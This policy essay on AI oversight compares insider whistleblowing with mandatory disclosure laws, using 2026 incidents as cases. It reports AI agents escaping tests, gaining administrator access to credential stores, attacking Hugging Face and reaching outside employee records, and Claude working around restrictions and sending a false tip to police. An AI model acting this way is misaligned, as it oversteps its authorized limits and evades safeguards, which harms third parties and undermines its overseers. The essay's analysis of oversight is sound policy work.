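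No insider had publicly supplied anything like this. An employee who had seen one transcript could truthfully have reported that Claude had attacked a real organization. That report would have made the incident sound worse than it was if it left out the faulty setup, and better than it was if it mentioned the setup but left out the signs that the models had discounted. A regulator needs both facts, and finding them took an investigation.

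A company's own account has weaknesses too. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behavior in the three incidents it had disclosed by the end of August. Casar (2026) replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this assurance while the company withheld the logs, and that it had said very little about the results of its follow-up experiments. Anthropic could have good reasons for not publishing the logs, which might teach others how to break into computers, but it could still show them to an agency in confidence.

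Companies' own reports can also come late. On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police site marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An insider could not have shortened the part of that delay before Anthropic noticed the tip.

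#### What California says OpenAI withheld

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that a company may disclose much less than it could. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Radar Digital reported the state's claim that only 27 of the more than 80 incidents were public when the state sued, which would leave at least 54 that were not.

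The complaint also describes some of the incidents. In one, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). In others, agents reached employee records at outside organizations, including names, birth dates and addresses.

No court has tested these allegations. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The company also said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Some of the redactions may have protected other organizations' secrets.

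Still, the state's account complicates both sides of the argument about insiders. If it is accurate, a subpoena failed to make a company disclose what it knew, and an insider who could name the missing incidents would have been very valuable. But the figure of 80 came from OpenAI. As far as is publicly known, no whistleblower supplied it, and probably none could have.

The company was also the only one able to warn all the victims. By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to what it called "misaligned agent activity," according to Nolan. This required matching its own records against other people's systems. An employee who told an agency about one break-in would have helped one victim at most, and only if the agency passed the warning on.

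### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside evaluators can sometimes see a company's data without relying on an employee to come forward. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and strengthen its safeguards.

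METR also concluded that a risk report Anthropic issued in August understated the acceleration. An employee who thought the same would have struggled to report it. An understatement is not always a lie, so there might have been no violation to report, and few officials could have judged who was right. METR had the expertise and the data, and it could state its conclusion under its own name without risking a job at Anthropic.

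But Anthropic decided whether to let METR in and what the public could read. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic could give the same evidence to an agency that keeps secrets, if there were one whose job was to receive it. In OpenAI's case, critics said METR had too little time and access during its six-day study of the Hugging Face breach. An insider can help by telling an agency what the evaluator did not get to see.

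### Who brought the facts out

| What came out | Who revealed it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face | July |
| Escapes and warning signs before the attack (from May 26) | OpenAI, in its own report | August 26 |
| The German wiki incident (months earlier) | Independent researchers and Reuters | September 4 |
| Two employees' warnings (months before July) | *The New York Times* | September 29 |
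| Claude's false tip to the police (July) | Anthropic | October 9 |
| Faster progress than Anthropic's August report conveyed | METR | November 5 |
| More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI | California, from OpenAI's own answers | November 16 |

None of these facts is known to have come out through a protected disclosure to an agency. The table tends to understate whistleblowers' role, though, because agencies keep their names, and often their reports, secret. A tip could have prompted one of the subpoenas without the public knowing. The table also leaves out anything that has never come to light.

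Three of the seven rows are the companies' own disclosures, counting OpenAI's answers to California. Each came under some kind of pressure or after the harm was done. OpenAI's August report followed a public attack, and its count of incidents followed a subpoena. Anthropic's October report followed weeks of questions from Congress about its earlier incidents. These disclosures are not evidence that either company would volunteer an AI risk finding that had not yet hurt or alarmed anyone.

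### The case for relying on insiders for now

Congress may take years to require AI companies to disclose their risk findings, and companies are training new models in the meantime. Insiders already work at these companies, and a legislature could protect many more of them with a short amendment, such as extending SB 53's whistleblower protections to every employee of a frontier developer. The legislature would not have to decide in advance which findings are dangerous.

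Insiders can also report things that no disclosure law is likely to require. An incident report covers what the model did and perhaps what caused it, but it is unlikely to include an executive's reply saying that the tests must go faster. A regulator may learn more about the next incident from that reply than from a full technical account of the last one. The central claim in California's lawsuit is that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, and evidence for a claim like that usually comes from emails and witnesses.

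One insider can also make a subpoena much more effective. A company can answer a request for "all documents about security incidents" with blog posts and then argue for months about what the request covers. This is much harder when the request names two emails, who sent them and in which week. An agency with few technical staff gains the most, because it does not have to search through material it does not understand.

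The two OpenAI employees, however, had the right information but took it to the people least inclined to act. Better protection might have changed that, or they might have preferred to keep the matter inside the company anyway. Many employees like their employers and think an outside report would do more harm than good. Because insider reports depend on someone's willingness to break with colleagues, they will work only occasionally, and a regulator cannot know in advance which dangers they will miss.

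### The case for mandatory disclosure

A disclosure law puts the duty to report on the organization that has the records, so it does not depend on an employee being brave enough to come forward. It can set a deadline and require every company to report the same kinds of events in the same form, which lets a regulator compare how often different developers' models escape. It can also require companies to report reassuring results along with alarming ones.

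A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, shows what such a law could look like for a small group of companies. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would apply to companies that have AI deals worth at least $100 million with the Defense Department and meet some other conditions. They would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, unauthorized access to their models, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a weakness or worrying behavior after finding it material.

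If OpenAI had been under this duty in May, and had decided on the day of the first escape that it was material, the Pentagon would have heard by June 2, at least four weeks before the attack. But OpenAI may not have decided that quickly. It let the test run, which suggests that the people in charge did not think the escape was so important, and a company that wants more time can take a while to decide whether something is material. A law could avoid this by counting the deadline from the event itself and listing events that must be reported regardless of what the company thinks of them, such as any unplanned connection from a test to the internet.

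The bill would reach few companies and might not cover Anthropic, which the Pentagon left out of the agreements it announced in May during a dispute over military uses of Claude. It would also send the reports to the Pentagon, a customer that would care about threats to its own systems and perhaps less about a German wiki.

A more basic objection to disclosure laws is that companies willing to hide their findings will also leave them out of required reports. Volkswagen filed its applications and lied in them. If California is right, OpenAI withheld most of what it knew even when subpoenaed, and a subpoena is a stronger legal demand than a routine reporting requirement. A disclosure law works well on companies that are careless or unsure what to report, and OpenAI's admission that it lacked clear standards suggests that this is part of the problem. It works less well on companies that have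 decided to hide what they know.

A badly designed disclosure duty could also lead companies to monitor their agents less, just as the threat of insider reports might lead them to skip tests. OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control, and lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed that the number now appears in the opening pages of the state's lawsuit against it. California would answer that it sued over the danger and the deception, and that OpenAI should have supplied the details. Both points can be true. A legislature could reduce the problem by treating a prompt and complete report more leniently than an omission, much as the False Claims Act does for companies that confess within 30 days. It could also require a minimum of monitoring, so that companies cannot lower their incident counts by monitoring less.

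### How each depends on the other

Where the law protects only reports of lawbreaking, every disclosure duty gives employees another kind of violation to report. If the law required developers to report any escape from a test within a week, an employee who knew of an escape and saw no report by then would know of a violation. California's general whistleblower law would then protect the employee for telling the attorney general, regardless of the employee's job or how small the danger was.

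The duty to disclose would also help inside the company. Without it, OpenAI's executives could tell two worried employees that the tests had to go faster. That answer would have been harder to give if the employees had emailed to point out that a report was due by Friday.

Insiders are often the only people who can tell a regulator that a report is missing or false. An agency can check a report it receives, but not one that a company decided not to file, unless the incident reaches someone else's computers, as it did at Hugging Face. The Banks and Gillibrand bill would make companies certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete. Each certificate would give employees a specific statement to compare with what they knew. Because the companies are government contractors, a false certificate might even support a qui tam suit, if the employee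 could show that it mattered to the Pentagon's decision to pay.

Insider reports and company disclosures also correct each other's errors. If an employee misreads a frightening transcript, the company's logs can show that, and if a company calls a finding minor, the employee who ran the test can explain why it is not. This works only if somebody receives and understands both accounts, a job now split among California's emergency office, its attorney general, the FTC and a few members of Congress. An evaluator such as METR could do much of the technical work for them, but only if the law let it pass on what it saw.

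Neither employee reports nor disclosure laws can reveal a problem that nobody has noticed. In July, nobody at OpenAI was watching the agents. A regulator can require a company to assign someone to watch its agents and to keep a record of what that person sees. Employees can then report whether the company complied.
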